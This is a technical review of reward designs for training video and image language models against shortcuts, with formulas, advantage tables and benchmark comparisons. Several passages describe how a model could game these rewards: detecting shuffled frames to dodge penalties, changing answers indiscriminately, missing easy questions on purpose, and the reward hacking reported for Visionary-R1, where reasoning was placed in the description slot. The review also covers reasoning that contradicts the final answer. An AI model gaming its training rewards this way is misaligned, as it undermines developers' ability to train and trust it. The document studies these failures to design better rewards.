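| Correct, unchanged | +1 | −0.74 | −1.48 |
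| Wrong | −1 | −0.49 | +0.07 |

With a shared answer, a penalty below 0.9 cancels out, just as T-GRPO's bonus does in the argument of Du and colleagues. A penalty above 0.9 reverses the training signal on every question that the model also gets right from shuffled frames, and making it larger has no further effect. Penalties of 1 and 2 would then give the same advantages, apart from small effects of format. The difference between Xu's two penalised runs, 0.67 against 0.48, would have to come mostly from chance. The runs would then support only a contrast between some penalty and none, not the claim that a stronger penalty suppresses the shortcut further.

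With separate answers, the strength of the penalty does matter, which is consistent with Xu's graded result. But pairing does not help the program identify the rollouts that relied on a shortcut. If the model writes its two responses independently, chance determines whether a correct rollout matches its partner. A rollout that followed the cooking and one that spotted the frying pan are equally likely to be penalised, because their partners come from the same distribution of shuffled answers.

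The graded result would also make sense if Xu's version of GRPO subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In that case the penalty's size matters whether the shuffled answer is shared or separate, and we can work out where it pushes a model that ignores order. Let *q* be the probability that such a model answers a question correctly, which is the same with ordered and shuffled frames. A correct answer then earns 1 − λ*q* on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. The two are equal when

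$$q=\frac{0.9}{\lambda}$$

Training makes the correct answer more likely below this value and less likely above it. The value is 90% for λ = 1 and 45% for λ = 2. If training does divide by the standard deviation and samples one shared shuffled answer, it is 50% for both. These are probabilities for sampled answers, whereas Xu tested the model's most likely answer, so they don't predict the measured accuracies directly. But they show that a model can reduce its penalties by getting easy questions wrong some of the time, without learning anything about the video.

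### Starting the penalty early or late

The timing runs all used λ = 1 for 50 steps. Penalties that started early reduced the unchanged-answer rate to 0.60, while late ones left it between 0.78 and 0.88. Xu concludes that there is a critical window for intervening, and that a shortcut is harder to remove than to prevent.

The advice to start early seems reasonable, but the experiment does not establish that a late penalty cannot work. A late run starts from a rate of about 0.91, so it has further to fall in the same 50 steps. The rate in the run with λ = 1 from the beginning also rose before it fell, but that run had 150 steps. Continuing the late runs until they levelled off would show whether their rates could fall further.

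A late penalty should also act slowly for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct and unchanged, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from that group, however large the penalty. This happens in about 10% of groups if each rollout has a 75% chance of being correct and unchanged, and in about 66% if the chance is 95%. A model that has trained for longer without a penalty is usually more confident, so more of its groups contribute nothing when the penalty is introduced. The same delay would occur if the model were confident because it had watched carefully.

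One could test this by sampling more varied responses in the late runs, so that fewer groups are uniform. If the rate then fell as fast as in the early runs, the window would be a property of the algorithm. Repeated runs would also help, by showing how much results vary between runs. The early start reached 0.60 in 50 steps, while the run with the same penalty from step zero levelled off at 0.67. Xu's account of the window does not predict that a slightly later start should do better, so the difference of about 7 points may just be variation between runs.

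### Questions whose answer should stay the same

The penalty also applies to static questions, such as one about the colour of a car. The calculation of *q* above applies to them even for an ideal viewer.

Xu chose diagnostic questions about order and progression to limit this problem in the measurement, but a question about time does not always depend on frame order. *Large Language Models are Temporal and Causal Reasoners for Video Question Answering* (2023) explains that the temporal questions in NExT-QA ask about previous, next or present actions. One example asks what a man in red does before a man in white cuts a ribbon. A model may need to know which action came first, but shuffled frames are enough if the man in red does only one of the listed actions anywhere in the video. A question about what someone does during another action may need only one moment of the video.

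Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, estimated how common such questions are. They gave all 4,996 questions in their NExT-QA set to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, first without the video and then with ordered and shuffled frames. Both models answered 34.8% of the questions correctly from text alone, and another 37.6% correctly with the frames in order and after each of two shuffles. Only 8.75% were questions that at least one model got right with ordered frames and wrong after shuffling. The remaining 18.8% fitted none of these groups.

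Temporal questions make up 29% of NExT-QA. If all the order-dependent questions that Feng, Lai and colleagues found were temporal, they would account for about 30% of the temporal questions. On a set where 30% of questions depend on order, an ideal viewer who guesses among five options on those questions when the order is lost would have an unchanged-answer rate of 0.70 + 0.30/5 = 0.76. Xu's untrained model started at roughly that rate.

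The match may well be a coincidence. Some of the unclassified 18.8% probably depend on order too, and Xu may have selected questions that depend on it more than usual. But by the same formula, an ideal viewer would match Xu's final rates of 0.91, 0.67 and 0.48 if about 89%, 59% and 35% of the questions, respectively, were static. Without a count of the static questions among the 640, nobody can tell whether the strong penalty brought the model closer to the ideal or pushed it well past.

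Sadhu and Cooper's results on their own NExT-QA set suggest that a high share of its examples are static. None of their models, trained or untrained, had a clear order advantage on this set, although the uncertainty ranges were wide enough to hide a modest one. Sadhu and Cooper suggest giving credit for order only on examples where a valid reordering changes the correct answer.

### Testing with the shuffle used in training

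Xu calls the diagnostic set out-of-distribution, but only its questions were absent from training, not the alteration applied to them. The reward penalises answers that stay the same after a random shuffle, which is also what the unchanged-answer rate measures. A lower rate therefore shows that the model's reaction to shuffling carries over to new questions, but not whether the model has learned to use the order of events.

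A model could pass this test just by noticing that the frames are out of order. In a shuffled cooking clip, the pan is on the stove in one frame, absent in the next and back again in the third. Detecting such jumps is much easier than working out what the woman did after opening the fridge. A model that answers normally when the frames run smoothly and picks another option when they jump would avoid every penalty without losing any accuracy, even if it based its normal answers only on seeing the frying pan.

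Xu's accuracy figures show that the trained models did not learn this trick cleanly, since it would not have lowered their accuracy on ordered frames. They may have learned part of it. The 14% and 17% of answers that were correct and changed after shuffling could include some that depended on the order of events, some that changed because the input looked odd, and some that changed by chance. The unchanged-answer rate does not distinguish between these cases. How directly the reward encourages the trick also depends on the implementation. If training updates the model only on its responses to the original video, any tendency to spoil the shuffled answers would be a side effect.

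Static questions, such as what colour a car is, would help to show whether the penalised models had learned to react to the shuffling itself. A model that uses frame order should still answer these questions correctly when the frames are shuffled, so if the penalised models began to get them wrong only on shuffled frames, that would confirm the problem. Playing the videos backwards would be another check, because reversed frames still run smoothly.

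A single author ran this experiment on a single model, and the results could differ for models that handle frame positions in another way. Within those limits, the experiment is good evidence that a penalty can change how often a model's answers change when the frames are shuffled. The evidence that the penalised models used the videos better is much weaker, because most of the additional answer changes occurred where the model had answered wrongly on the original video.

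## Training on altered videos: matched comparisons of the reward designs

Xu's penalty applied to every unchanged answer, even when the alteration had no bearing on the question, such as one about the colour of a car. Du and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Relational Policy Optimization (CRPO), first determines whether an alteration should change the answer, then trains the model on its responses to both the original and the altered video. The researchers also reran GRPO, T-GRPO and ArrowRL on the same models and training questions, which removes the differences in data and starting model that make the earlier studies hard to compare.

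### Deciding whether the answer should change

DeepSeek-R1, a text-only language model, sorts the video questions once before training begins. It is given each question with its options and correct answer, and predicts separately whether mirroring the video left to right or playing it backwards would change that answer. Du and colleagues call this step the task router. The examples in the table are invented.

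| Label | Example | Alteration | Share of 21,165 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Is the door opening or closing? | Reversal | 73.6% |
| Spatial | Is the cup to the left of the plate? | Mirroring | 2.3% |
| Spatiotemporal | Does the car drive left or right? | Either, at random | 4.1% |
| Static | What colour is the car? | Either | 20.0% |

Questions with any of the first three labels are the dynamic questions. To check the labels, Du and colleagues watched the videos for 200 questions and relabelled the questions by hand. They agreed with the router on 188. Eight of the 12 disagreements were between "temporal" and "spatiotemporal", and reversal is a valid alteration for both labels.

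The 80% dynamic share is not directly comparable with the audit of NExT-QA by Feng, Lai and colleagues, which found that only 8.75% of questions clearly depended on frame order. The router labels a question dynamic if reversing the video would change the right answer, while the audit counted questions that two strong models could no longer answer after the frames were shuffled. If one frame or the wording gives away the answer to a dynamic question, models may still answer it after shuffling. These are the questions on which an answer-only reward leaves shortcuts unpenalised, so CRPO can help most with them.

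### Two rewards on one scale

The model generates eight rollouts on the original video and eight on the altered one, and is trained on both sets. T-GRPO and ArrowRL, by contrast, use the responses to the altered video only to adjust the rewards of the original rollouts.

For the original video, $c_i$ is 1 if rollout *i* gives the correct answer *y*. For the altered video, $b_j$ is 1 if rollout *j* responds as expected, which means any answer except *y* for a dynamic question and *y* itself for a static one. The rewards are

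$$R_i=c_i+\lambda\,c_i\,\bar b+f_i$$

$$\tilde R_j=w\,\bigl(b_j+\lambda\,b_j\,\bar c+\tilde f_j\bigr)$$

where $\bar c$ and $\bar b$ are the group averages and *f* is the format reward. The middle term in each formula is the relational bonus. Du and colleagues set its strength λ to 0.3 and the weight *w* of the altered branch to 0.5.

Suppose 75% of the original rollouts are correct and 50% of the altered ones respond as expected. Before the format reward, a correct original rollout earns 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.15. An altered rollout that responds as expected earns 0.5 × (1 + 0.3 × 0.75) = 0.61.

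CRPO gives every correct original rollout in the group the same bonus, as T-GRPO does. CRPO's bonus does not simply cancel out like T-GRPO's, because CRPO subtracts each group's mean but divides both groups by one standard deviation, calculated over all 16 centred rewards. The bonus can therefore shift weight between the original and altered branches, although it still cannot change the ranking within either.

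The size of that shift follows from the formulas. The table continues the example, assuming that every rollout has the right format.

| Rollouts | CRPO advantage | Without the relational bonus | With a separate scale for each branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, correct (6 of 8) | +0.70 | +0.71 | +0.58 |
| Original, wrong (2 of 8) | −2.09 | −2.12 | −1.73 |
| Altered, as expected (4 of 8) | +0.74 | +0.71 | +1.00 |
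| Altered, not as expected (4 of 8) | −0.74 | −0.71 | −1.00 |

The bonus has little effect here because, at λ = 0.3, it can change the weight of one branch relative to the other by at most 30%.

The shared scale matters more, especially for a model that cannot yet tell the two videos apart. On a dynamic question, such a model answers *y* equally often for both. The original rollouts push it towards *y* and the altered ones push it away. If each branch had its own scale, the two pushes would be equally strong on average, so the model would learn nothing from the question. With CRPO's settings, the push towards *y* is roughly 1.5 to 2.6 times as strong as the push away when both groups contain both right and wrong responses. Xu's larger penalties could give a wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one, but CRPO never subtracts anything from the reward for a correct answer to the original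 video.

This protection disappears if all eight original rollouts are correct, because they then contribute nothing and the standard deviation depends only on the altered rollouts. The weight of 0.5 cancels out, and an evenly split altered group gets advantages of ±1.41, almost twice the ±0.74 in the table. On questions the model has mastered, CRPO therefore trains mostly on the altered video, for which it has no answer key.

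### Credit for any changed answer

Reversing a video can leave a question without a correct option. In the reversed cooking clip, the fried eggs turn raw and go back into the fridge, which then closes, so none of the listed activities comes after the fridge opens. Du and colleagues therefore add "None of the above" to multiple-choice questions during training, but not during testing. This option is always wrong for the original video, but on the altered video of a dynamic question it earns the same credit as any other changed answer.

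A model could exploit this option by choosing it for every altered video. In the 4-billion-parameter run, however, the model chose it in only a few percent of original rollouts, and its use in altered ones levelled off at about 25% after the early part of training. The option seems to protect ordinary accuracy. When Du and colleagues trained without it, the score on MVBench, a general benchmark, fell to 63.7%, compared with 68.6% for full CRPO and 67.5% before any training. When no listed answer fits the altered video, a reward without this option encourages the model to pick an answer that the video contradicts.

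Even with the option, the reward does not require the new answer to be right. If a clip of a door opening is played backwards, "closing" is correct, but "staying still" and "none of the above" receive the same reward. A model could therefore earn the reward by looking for signs of reversal, such as smoke sinking into a chimney, and then giving any answer other than its usual one.

Du and colleagues expect the static questions to discourage models from changing answers indiscriminately, and these questions do penalise a model that changes its answer about the colour of a car. But the wording usually shows whether a question is static, which is why a text-only router can sort the questions. A model could therefore keep its answers to questions about colour and change its answers to questions about motion without working out what happens in the altered video. Du and colleagues used matched pairs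 to measure how often the changed answers of CRPO's models are correct, which would indicate whether the models do this.

### Two benchmarks of matched pairs

DyBench, which Du and colleagues built for this purpose, contains 1,507 matched pairs covering three tasks:

| Task | How the two videos differ | Options | Pair accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible Dynamics (such as opening or closing) | One runs backwards | 3 | 11.1% |
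| Moving Direction | One is mirrored, and sometimes also runs backwards | 4 | 6.3% |
| Event Sequence (which of two events came first) | The same two segments, joined in opposite orders | 2 | 25.0% |

People checked every pair for consistent content and unambiguous answers. Du and colleagues then tested whether models could solve the pairs with less than the full video:

| Pair accuracy (%) | Full video | One random frame | Shuffled frames | Text only |
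|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.9 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.4 | 7.2 | 10.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with CRPO | 58.1 | 7.4 | 13.2 | 1.1 |
| Random guessing | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Scores below chance are normal on DyBench, because a model that gives both videos the same answer fails the pair. The results show that DyBench requires frames in order, but not that it requires a model to follow movement. Du and colleagues tested random frames but not first frames, so a model might solve many pairs by knowing which frame comes first and recognising what is in it.

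Their second paired benchmark, *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), comes from another group and has 600 test items, each with two videos and two questions. The videos show nearly the same objects and setting but differ in timing or movement, and each question has a different correct answer for each video. A model gets credit for an item only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos. Guessing would succeed on 6.3% of items, and people succeeded on 98.2%.

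Most TimeBlind pairs are separate recordings rather than edits of one clip. People filmed 57.7% of them, 18.3% come from simulation, and the rest use different segments of the same internet video. The questions also cover things that CRPO's alterations do not directly target, such as how forcefully someone moves or whether two events overlap. Spotting a reversed or mirrored video therefore helps little on TimeBlind, which makes it a better test than DyBench of whether a model has learned something general.

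Scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the test setup. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 19.7% when Li and colleagues gave the model one frame per second and 27.8% when Du and colleagues gave it 32 frames per video. That difference is about as large as CRPO's whole gain on the same model, so only comparisons within one paper are informative.

### The rewards under equal conditions

Du and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Every method used the same video, image and text questions, the same learning rate and eight rollouts per original video. The table gives pair accuracy for DyBench, the four-way score for TimeBlind and ordinary accuracy for the other three benchmarks.

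| Score (%) | DyBench | TimeBlind | TempCompass | Video-MME | MVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained** | 45.4 | 26.5 | 71.6 | 62.2 | 67.5 |
| GRPO | 48.2 | 28.0 | 72.2 | 62.1 | 68.7 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 50.2 | 29.0 | 74.0 | 62.3 | 70.2 |
| T-GRPO | 49.8 | 29.0 | 73.5 | 63.4 | 70.3 |
| ArrowRL | 47.5 | 26.8 | 71.6 | 62.2 | 69.9 |
| CRPO | 54.8 | 31.7 | 74.2 | 63.0 | 68.6 |
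| **Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained** | 50.4 | 27.8 | 75.1 | 64.9 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 52.4 | 30.5 | 75.5 | 64.5 | 69.1 |
| T-GRPO | 54.5 | 32.5 | 75.4 | 65.0 | 69.5 |
| ArrowRL | 52.2 | 29.3 | 74.9 | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| CRPO | 58.1 | 36.0 | 77.4 | 65.6 | 69.7 |

GRPO with 16 rollouts is the most useful control because T-GRPO also generates 16 responses per question in these runs. Eight of T-GRPO's responses are to shuffled frames and never update the model. At 4B, ordinary GRPO with 16 rollouts did as well as T-GRPO on DyBench and TimeBlind without using shuffled frames, as one would expect if T-GRPO's bonus mostly cancels out. This suggests that anyone with enough compute for T-GRPO's extra responses could use it for more plain GRPO rollouts instead.

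CRPO also generates 16 responses and updates the model on all of them. It scored 4.6 points higher than the 16-rollout control on DyBench and 2.7 points higher on TimeBlind. Plain GRPO still scored lower than CRPO when shown twice as much data, reaching 48.4% on DyBench and 27.3% on TimeBlind. Du and colleagues ran neither control at 8B, so CRPO's lead there is over methods that train on half as many responses.

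CRPO's lead on DyBench is unlikely to come from a lucky set of test questions, but its lead on TimeBlind could at either model size. If the scores were independent, the choice of questions would give the difference between two models a standard error of about 1.8 points on DyBench and 2.6 on TimeBlind. The true errors are probably smaller because all the models answered the same questions. CRPO also came first on both benchmarks at both sizes, which makes luck a less convincing explanation.

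Du and colleagues report one result for each setting, with no repeated runs or confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell how much the results vary between training runs. They also built DyBench and reran the competing methods themselves. They report how DyBench accuracy varies with CRPO's two weights, but they report no similar search for the other methods. None of this shows that the comparison is biased, but an independent rerun would be more useful than another benchmark.

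The ArrowRL results show why a competitor's rerun of a method should be interpreted with caution. Du and colleagues' rerun of ArrowRL raised pair accuracy on DyBench by only about 2 points at either model size, slightly less than plain GRPO did. They also tested the model that Xue and colleagues released, which scored 50.1%. If that model was built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 44.1%, the published training raised pair accuracy by 6 points.

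Besides using a different starting model, the rerun replaced Xue and colleagues' captions and open questions about direction with general question-and-answer data and exact matching, where ArrowRL's bonus often cancels out. The matched comparison therefore shows that ArrowRL's reward adds little on this kind of data, but it doesn't show that the published recipe fails. The released model scored 20.2% on TimeBlind, below Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 22.5%, so its gain on DyBench may be specific to playback direction.

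The rerun of T-GRPO also differs from the original, since Feng and colleagues used a supervised stage and a length bonus. At 4B, the rerun still beats GRPO by 1.3 points on TempCompass and 1.6 on MVBench, the same margins as in the original paper. At 8B, it scores 0.1 points lower than GRPO on TempCompass and 0.4 points higher on MVBench.

### Which parts of CRPO matter

Du and colleagues removed one component of CRPO at a time and retrained the 4B model. They also corrupted some of the router's labels at random.

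| Qwen3-VL-4B, score (%) | DyBench pairs | TimeBlind |
|---|---|---|
| Full CRPO | 54.8 | 31.7 |
| Without mirroring | 53.2 | 31.4 |
| Without reversal | 50.7 | 29.6 |
| Without the relational bonus | 51.2 | 30.5 |
| Without updates from altered videos | 48.8 | 29.4 |
| Without "None of the above" | 50.1 | 28.5 |
| 10% of router labels corrupted | 54.2 | 31.3 |
| 20% of router labels corrupted | 51.4 | 29.4 |

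The version without updates from altered videos still gives correct original rollouts the relational bonus. But the bonus cancels because there is nothing from the altered branch to compare against, so the method reduces to GRPO with larger advantages. Its DyBench score is only 0.6 points above plain GRPO's 48.2%, which supports this argument. The two methods' scores on the other four benchmarks differ by 0.3 to 1.4 points, which roughly indicates how much two nearly equivalent runs can differ.

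The drop without the relational bonus is harder to explain. Training on altered videos without the bonus scored 51.2%, only a point above GRPO with 16 rollouts. That would mean the bonus accounts for 3.6 points of CRPO's 4.6-point lead, even though it can only shift weight between the two branches. Du and colleagues also tried strengths of 0.1 and 0.5 and report only modest changes among the non-zero settings. At 0.1, the bonus changes the relative weight of the branches by no more than 10%, which seems unlikely to add several points. The single run without the bonus may have come out low by chance. If so, training on the altered videos accounts for more than 1 point of the lead.

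Two close variants of CRPO, one without mirroring and one with 10% of labels corrupted, scored above 53%, at least 3 points higher than GRPO with 16 rollouts. These results partly substitute for repeated runs, making it less likely that CRPO's 54.8% was due to chance.

CRPO tolerates some mistakes by the router but not many. If the router wrongly labels "is the door opening or closing?" as spatial, for example, CRPO mirrors the clip and rewards the model for changing an answer that is still correct. Corrupting 20% of the labels removed most of CRPO's lead over the 16-rollout control. The router's error rate in the manual check was 6%, and most of those errors were harmless, so labelling mistakes probably had little effect on the main runs.

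### Whether the changed answers were right

Results differ greatly between the three DyBench tasks, which the average doesn't show. The number of pairs a model got half right can be calculated from accuracy and pair accuracy, and it helps test the worry that CRPO teaches indiscriminate changes. In the table, the first figure in each cell is Du and colleagues' pair accuracy, and the other two follow by subtraction.

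| Qwen3-VL-4B: pairs with both / one / neither video right (%) | Untrained | T-GRPO | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible Dynamics | 64.3 / 29.2 / 6.5 | 68.3 / 27.4 / 4.3 | 77.7 / 18.2 / 4.1 |
| Event Sequence | 51.1 / 48.6 / 0.3 | 57.0 / 42.6 / 0.4 | 62.7 / 36.8 / 0.5 |
| Moving Direction | 18.0 / 44.2 / 37.8 | 21.8 / 45.8 / 32.4 | 21.0 / 41.6 / 37.4 |

Event Sequence has two options, so a model that gives the same answer to both videos in a pair gets exactly one right, and a model that changes its answer gets both right or both wrong. CRPO raised the share of pairs with both right by 11.6 points, while the share with neither right stayed almost at zero. So when the trained model gave different answers, it nearly always got the order right. If it had learned to change its answers at random, it would have got both wrong as often as both right. The results are similar for Reversible Dynamics,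 where the model also had a third option to avoid.

These results are the best evidence that CRPO teaches a model more than how to detect altered videos. They do not show whether the model follows events or relies on opening frames, because either would produce the same results.

Scores on Moving Direction hardly improved. CRPO scored 21.0% and T-GRPO 21.8% at 4B, and they scored 19.8% and 20.0% at 8B. At 4B, CRPO had fewer pairs with only one correct answer than T-GRPO, but more with none. This may be because rewarding a model for changing its answer gives it less information when there are more alternatives. If "left" is no longer correct, the model still has to choose among three other directions, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

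A simpler explanation is that the model may have trained on too few mirrored videos. Only 491 training questions were purely spatial, and about half of the 868 spatiotemporal ones would have used mirroring. Together these make up about 4% of the video questions. An experiment that gave the altered videos an answer key could distinguish between these explanations. Mirroring turns "left" into "right", so a program could grade many of these answers without new labels. If accuracy rose with the same number of mirrored videos, the vague reward would be the main limitation.

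Event Sequence is the most important test of Du and colleagues' claim of generalisation, because CRPO never trained on videos with reordered segments. At 8B, CRPO raised pair accuracy on this task from 59.7% to 70.5%, while plain GRPO reached 66.3% and T-GRPO 67.6%. At 4B, CRPO gained 11.6 points and GRPO gained 4.9. CRPO led T-GRPO by 5.7 points at 4B and 2.9 at 8B, but these leads are uncertain because the task has only about 400 pairs, judging by how the task scores combine into the overall score.

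Reordering is also closely related to reversal, because playing a video of two events backwards puts the later event first. The router's instructions list questions about first, last, before and after as examples of what reversal changes, so CRPO had already rewarded models for changing answers about order when the order changed. Unlike in reversal, each event in Event Sequence still runs forwards, so the model cannot rely on backward motion as a sign that its answer should change. Event Sequence is therefore a useful but limited test of transfer.

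### Shared sources in training and testing

DyBench and the training data both include videos from CLEVRER, a collection of simulated videos in which simple objects move and collide. DyBench uses CLEVRER for Moving Direction. Most of the training videos come from the Video-R1 collection, whose data page lists CLEVRER as one of its five video folders. Du and colleagues describe DyBench as strictly out-of-distribution and state that none of its source datasets appear in the training data, which is incorrect for CLEVRER.

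The training data also includes TVBench, the benchmark introduced in *Lost in Time*, which takes its own moving-direction questions from CLEVRER. In one of its templates, the model must identify which direction a grey cube moves, almost the same question as in DyBench. In other TVBench tasks, it must identify whether someone is putting on or taking off a jacket, or what a person did first. These tasks resemble Reversible Dynamics and Event Sequence, although their videos come from other datasets. Du and colleagues trained on 1,380 TVBench questions but do not say how many came from each task.

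LLaVA-Video-178K, another Video-R1 folder, may be a further source of overlap. *LLaVA-Video* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists Something-Something v2 among its ten video sources, and DyBench uses that dataset for Reversible Dynamics. It is unknown whether the Video-R1 selection and DyBench share any clips from it.

Du and colleagues follow the training corpus of *VideoAuto-R1* (2026). *VideoAuto-R1* manually removed test samples of the benchmarks it used for evaluation, but this could not have covered DyBench, which did not yet exist.

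The overlap weakens the claim that DyBench tests entirely unfamiliar material, but it does not explain why CRPO beat the other methods, because all of them trained on the same questions and the confirmed overlap affects the task on which CRPO gained least. CRPO might still have benefited more than the other methods from familiar question types, because it alone trained on altered copies of the videos. With a list of the source clips in both sets, researchers could remove the shared ones and check whether the ranking changes.

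### Results on ordinary benchmarks

CRPO improved every general score over the untrained models, but often by no more than other training methods did. On MVBench, it scored 68.6% at 4B, below T-GRPO (70.3%), GRPO with 16 rollouts (70.2%) and ArrowRL (69.9%), and tied with ArrowRL for the best score at 8B. On Video-MME, CRPO and T-GRPO were within 0.6 points of each other at both sizes.

Teaching a model frame order may do little to raise its scores on these benchmarks. *Lost in Time* reports that shuffling the frames lowered MVBench accuracy by only 3.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 6.4 for Tarsier-34B. CRPO also uses half of its responses to video questions on altered videos instead of the originals. The 4B result is consistent with this slightly lowering accuracy, although a gap of 1.6 points on 4,000 questions could also be chance.

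TempCompass depends more on time, and CRPO scored highest on it at both model sizes. At 4B, CRPO led the 16-rollout control by only 0.2 points. At 8B, it led GRPO by 1.9 points, but without a 16-rollout control for comparison. Li and colleagues note that TempCompass creates some of its pairs by playing videos backwards, which is one of the two alterations CRPO uses in training.

Du and colleagues point out that CRPO also improved accuracy on DyBench's original videos, from 76.2% to 79.5% at 4B, and so did not specialise in altered input. Accuracy on the altered half of the pairs, calculated from the published figures, rose from 54.0% to 61.1%. CRPO's advantage over the older T-GRPO at 4B was 1.0 point on the original videos and 2.4 points on the altered ones. At 8B, it was 0.8 and 2.4 points. Most of CRPO's advantage on DyBench is therefore on altered videos, two thirds or more of which use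 the same alterations as its training.

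## Rewards for using still images and for reasoning that supports the answer

Comparing ordered and shuffled frames cannot expose shortcuts on questions about charts, diagrams or photographs, because a still image has no frame order. The comparison also reveals little about the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. That reasoning may describe things that are not in the image or video, or support one option even though the model then chooses another. Several developers have therefore designed rewards for that reasoning.

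### Describing the image first

*Visionary-R1* (Xia, Zang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 272,600 questions about still images, without any worked examples of reasoning. With plain GRPO, the model learned to write short, uninformative reasoning, which was enough for easy training questions but not for harder ones. One test question showed a stem-and-leaf plot, which lists numbers by their tens digit, and asked how many shipments contained exactly 56 boxes. The model wrote a single sentence about looking for the number 56 and answered 1, but the correct answer was 0.

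Visionary-R1 makes the model describe the image, then reason, then answer. To check the description, the language part of the same model receives the question and the description but not the image, and tries to answer. The full reward is

$$R_i=r_a+r_f+0.1\,r_c$$

where $r_a$ is 1 for a correct answer, $r_f$ is 1 for the right format, and $r_c$ is 1 if the description alone led to the correct answer. A model trained to write descriptions without this bonus explained how stem-and-leaf plots work but did not read out the numbers. With the bonus, it listed all 11 values.

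Xia and colleagues tested the components on smaller training sets, using chart questions for the first two benchmarks below and questions about everyday scenes for the other two.

| Accuracy (%) | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with a description | Visionary-R1 (description and bonus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 61.5 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| MathVision | 19.1 | 18.2 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| MMStar | 52.4 | 54.2 | 60.4 | 62.9 |
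| MMBench | 82.1 | 82.6 | 85.5 | 87.6 |

Asking for a description raised scores by 2.7 to 6.2 points over GRPO, and a bonus for the description's content added about 2 more. Those 2 points may not come from the bonus, because Visionary-R1 also changes the penalty for drifting from the original model, gradually lowering its strength from the usual 0.04 to zero. When Xia and colleagues kept it at 0.04 throughout, Visionary-R1 scored 60.9% on MathVista and 19.3% on MathVision, below the version without the bonus. They do not specify in the ablation whether that version used a fixed penalty or the new schedule. If the penalty was fixed, the bonus lowered accuracy, which recovered only with the new schedule. If that version used the new schedule, the 2 points came from the bonus.

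With a fixed penalty of 0.04, training collapsed after about 700 steps and the model wrote long, meaningless text. With a weaker fixed penalty of 0.008, the model put a short chain of reasoning where the description belonged and left the reasoning section empty, which Xia and colleagues classify as reward hacking. They had anticipated this and instructed the grader to reject any description containing explanations or conclusions, but the model did it anyway. Gradually lowering the penalty reduced the problem by controlling how far the model could drift at each stage, but it did not make the test harder to exploit.

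The test also checks whether the grader gets the right answer, not whether the description is true. If the grader can answer from the question's wording alone, any description earns the bonus, even a false one, so the model could benefit from this gap without deliberately exploiting it. Much of the gap would close if the model got the bonus only when its description made the grader more likely to answer correctly than it would be with no description.

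With a weight of 0.1, the bonus has little effect in a group that mixes correct and wrong answers. If four of eight rollouts are correct and two of those four have useful descriptions, their advantages are +1.09, compared with +0.90 for the other two. But if all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, and half the rollouts have useful descriptions, those rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1. This can help when all the answers are wrong, because a description good enough for another reader to answer from is worth reinforcing even if the model's own reasoning then failed.

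*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) instead compares a model's outputs on the original image and on a masked copy. BSPO makes a similar comparison for video to find tokens that respond to a weakened copy. A difference between the two outputs shows that the image affected the output, but not that the model read it correctly. A model that misreads 26 on a chart as 28 depends on the image as much as one that reads it properly. These comparisons guard against the result reported in *Thinking with Deltas*, where trained models scored as well from text alone as with images, but they can't distinguish correct readings from incorrect ones without the answer key.

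### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

In an example from *Video-R2* (Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues, 2025), the question is what a player in a video game sees on leaving a building. Video-R1 reasoned that players usually meet their teammates at such moments and concluded "his teammates", but then gave the correct final answer, "smoke". A reward based only on the final answer would reinforce the whole response, including the guess about teammates.

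To measure how often this happens, Maaz and colleagues calculate think–answer consistency, the share of a model's correct answers that match the conclusion of its reasoning. Video-R1 averaged 73.6% across 11 benchmarks, so for about a quarter of its correct answers, the reasoning supported a different answer or reached no clear conclusion.

Answer-only training seems to make the problem worse. In Maaz and colleagues' own training runs, supervised learning on worked examples raised consistency to 96.8%, and GRPO then lowered it to 76.8% while raising accuracy from 48.9% to 52.3%. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller drop. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the share of responses whose reasoning and answer agreed fell from 82.3% to 79.7% on the video benchmark MMVU and from 85.2% to 81.3%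 on MathVista.

Huang and colleagues also sorted the mismatches between reasoning and answers in Video-R1's responses to MMVU. Sound reasoning preceded a wrong answer in 18.4% of responses, and flawed reasoning preceded a correct answer in only 2.5%. The second kind of mismatch suggests a shortcut, while the first looks more like a mistake at the last step. GRPO nevertheless penalises the sound reasoning along with the mistake.

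A mismatch between the written reasoning and the answer is good evidence that the answer did not follow from that reasoning. A match is weaker evidence that it did, because a model may choose an option early and then write reasoning to justify it.

### Shuffling the options instead of the frames

Huang and colleagues' method, ACRE, tests whether the model's reasoning supports its answer. After the model has written its reasoning and chosen an option, the training program shuffles the options and has it choose again, given the same video and the same reasoning. Only the option labels have moved, so ACRE treats a changed answer as a fault. Frame-order tests instead change the evidence, so they treat an unchanged answer as suspicious.

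ACRE adds 1 to the ordinary reward if both answers are correct, 0.9 if exactly one is, 0.3 if the model gives the same wrong answer twice, and nothing if it gives two different wrong answers. The table applies these values to an invented group of eight rollouts, four in the first row and one in each other row. A correct first answer is assumed to earn 1, and the table leaves out rewards for format and length.

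| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Total reward | Advantage under ACRE | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 2.0 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| Correct | Wrong | 1.9 | +0.64 | +0.77 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.9 | −0.61 | −1.29 |
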